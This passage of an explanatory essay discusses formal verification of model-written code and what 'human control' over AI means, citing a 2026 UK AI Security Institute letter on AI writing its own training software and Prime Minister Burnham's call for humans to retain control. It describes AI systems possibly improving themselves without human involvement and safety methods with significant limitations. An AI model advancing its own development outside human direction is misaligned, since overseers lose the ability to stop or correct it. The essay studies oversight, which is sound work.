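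A mathematical description of a program can also differ from the program itself. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, asked a model to describe one of the company's software packages in Lean and got 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, call this an excellent way to find bugs but say it doesn't yet show whether the code is correct, because the proofs are about the model's description of the code. They think the hard part of verification has moved from writing proofs to choosing what to prove. Their company sells expertise in this, but independent engineers agree that "verified" can mislead. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification but says people mean many different things by the term.

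### "Human control" in late 2026

AI companies also use models to write the software that trains their next models. The UK's AI Security Institute raised concerns about this in a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in November 2026. The institute was highly uncertain whether AI could eventually do this work without any human involvement. Burnham read part of the letter to a parliamentary committee on November 30, and the MP Liam Byrne (2026) published the exchange as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

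According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham called on governments to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The principle does not define control. Burnham was responding to the prospect of AI improving itself without people, so he seems to have meant mainly that people should keep the authority to direct and stop AI development. They could have that authority without understanding how a model works. Byrne wrote that Burnham's principles drew on a report Byrne's committee had published two weeks earlier.

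Control could also mean limiting capability. AI companies could, for example, agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and go past each one only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. This would not require understanding the models either, since testers can measure how well a model does a task without knowing how it does it.

A programmer in 1960 who controlled a piece of code could usually say what it would do. People could stop an AI system, or limit its abilities, without being able to predict its behavior. But as Wiener observed, people with the authority to stop a system still need to know when to stop it. A limit that depends on safeguards also works only if someone can judge the safeguards. The AI Security Institute told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems,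 according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).
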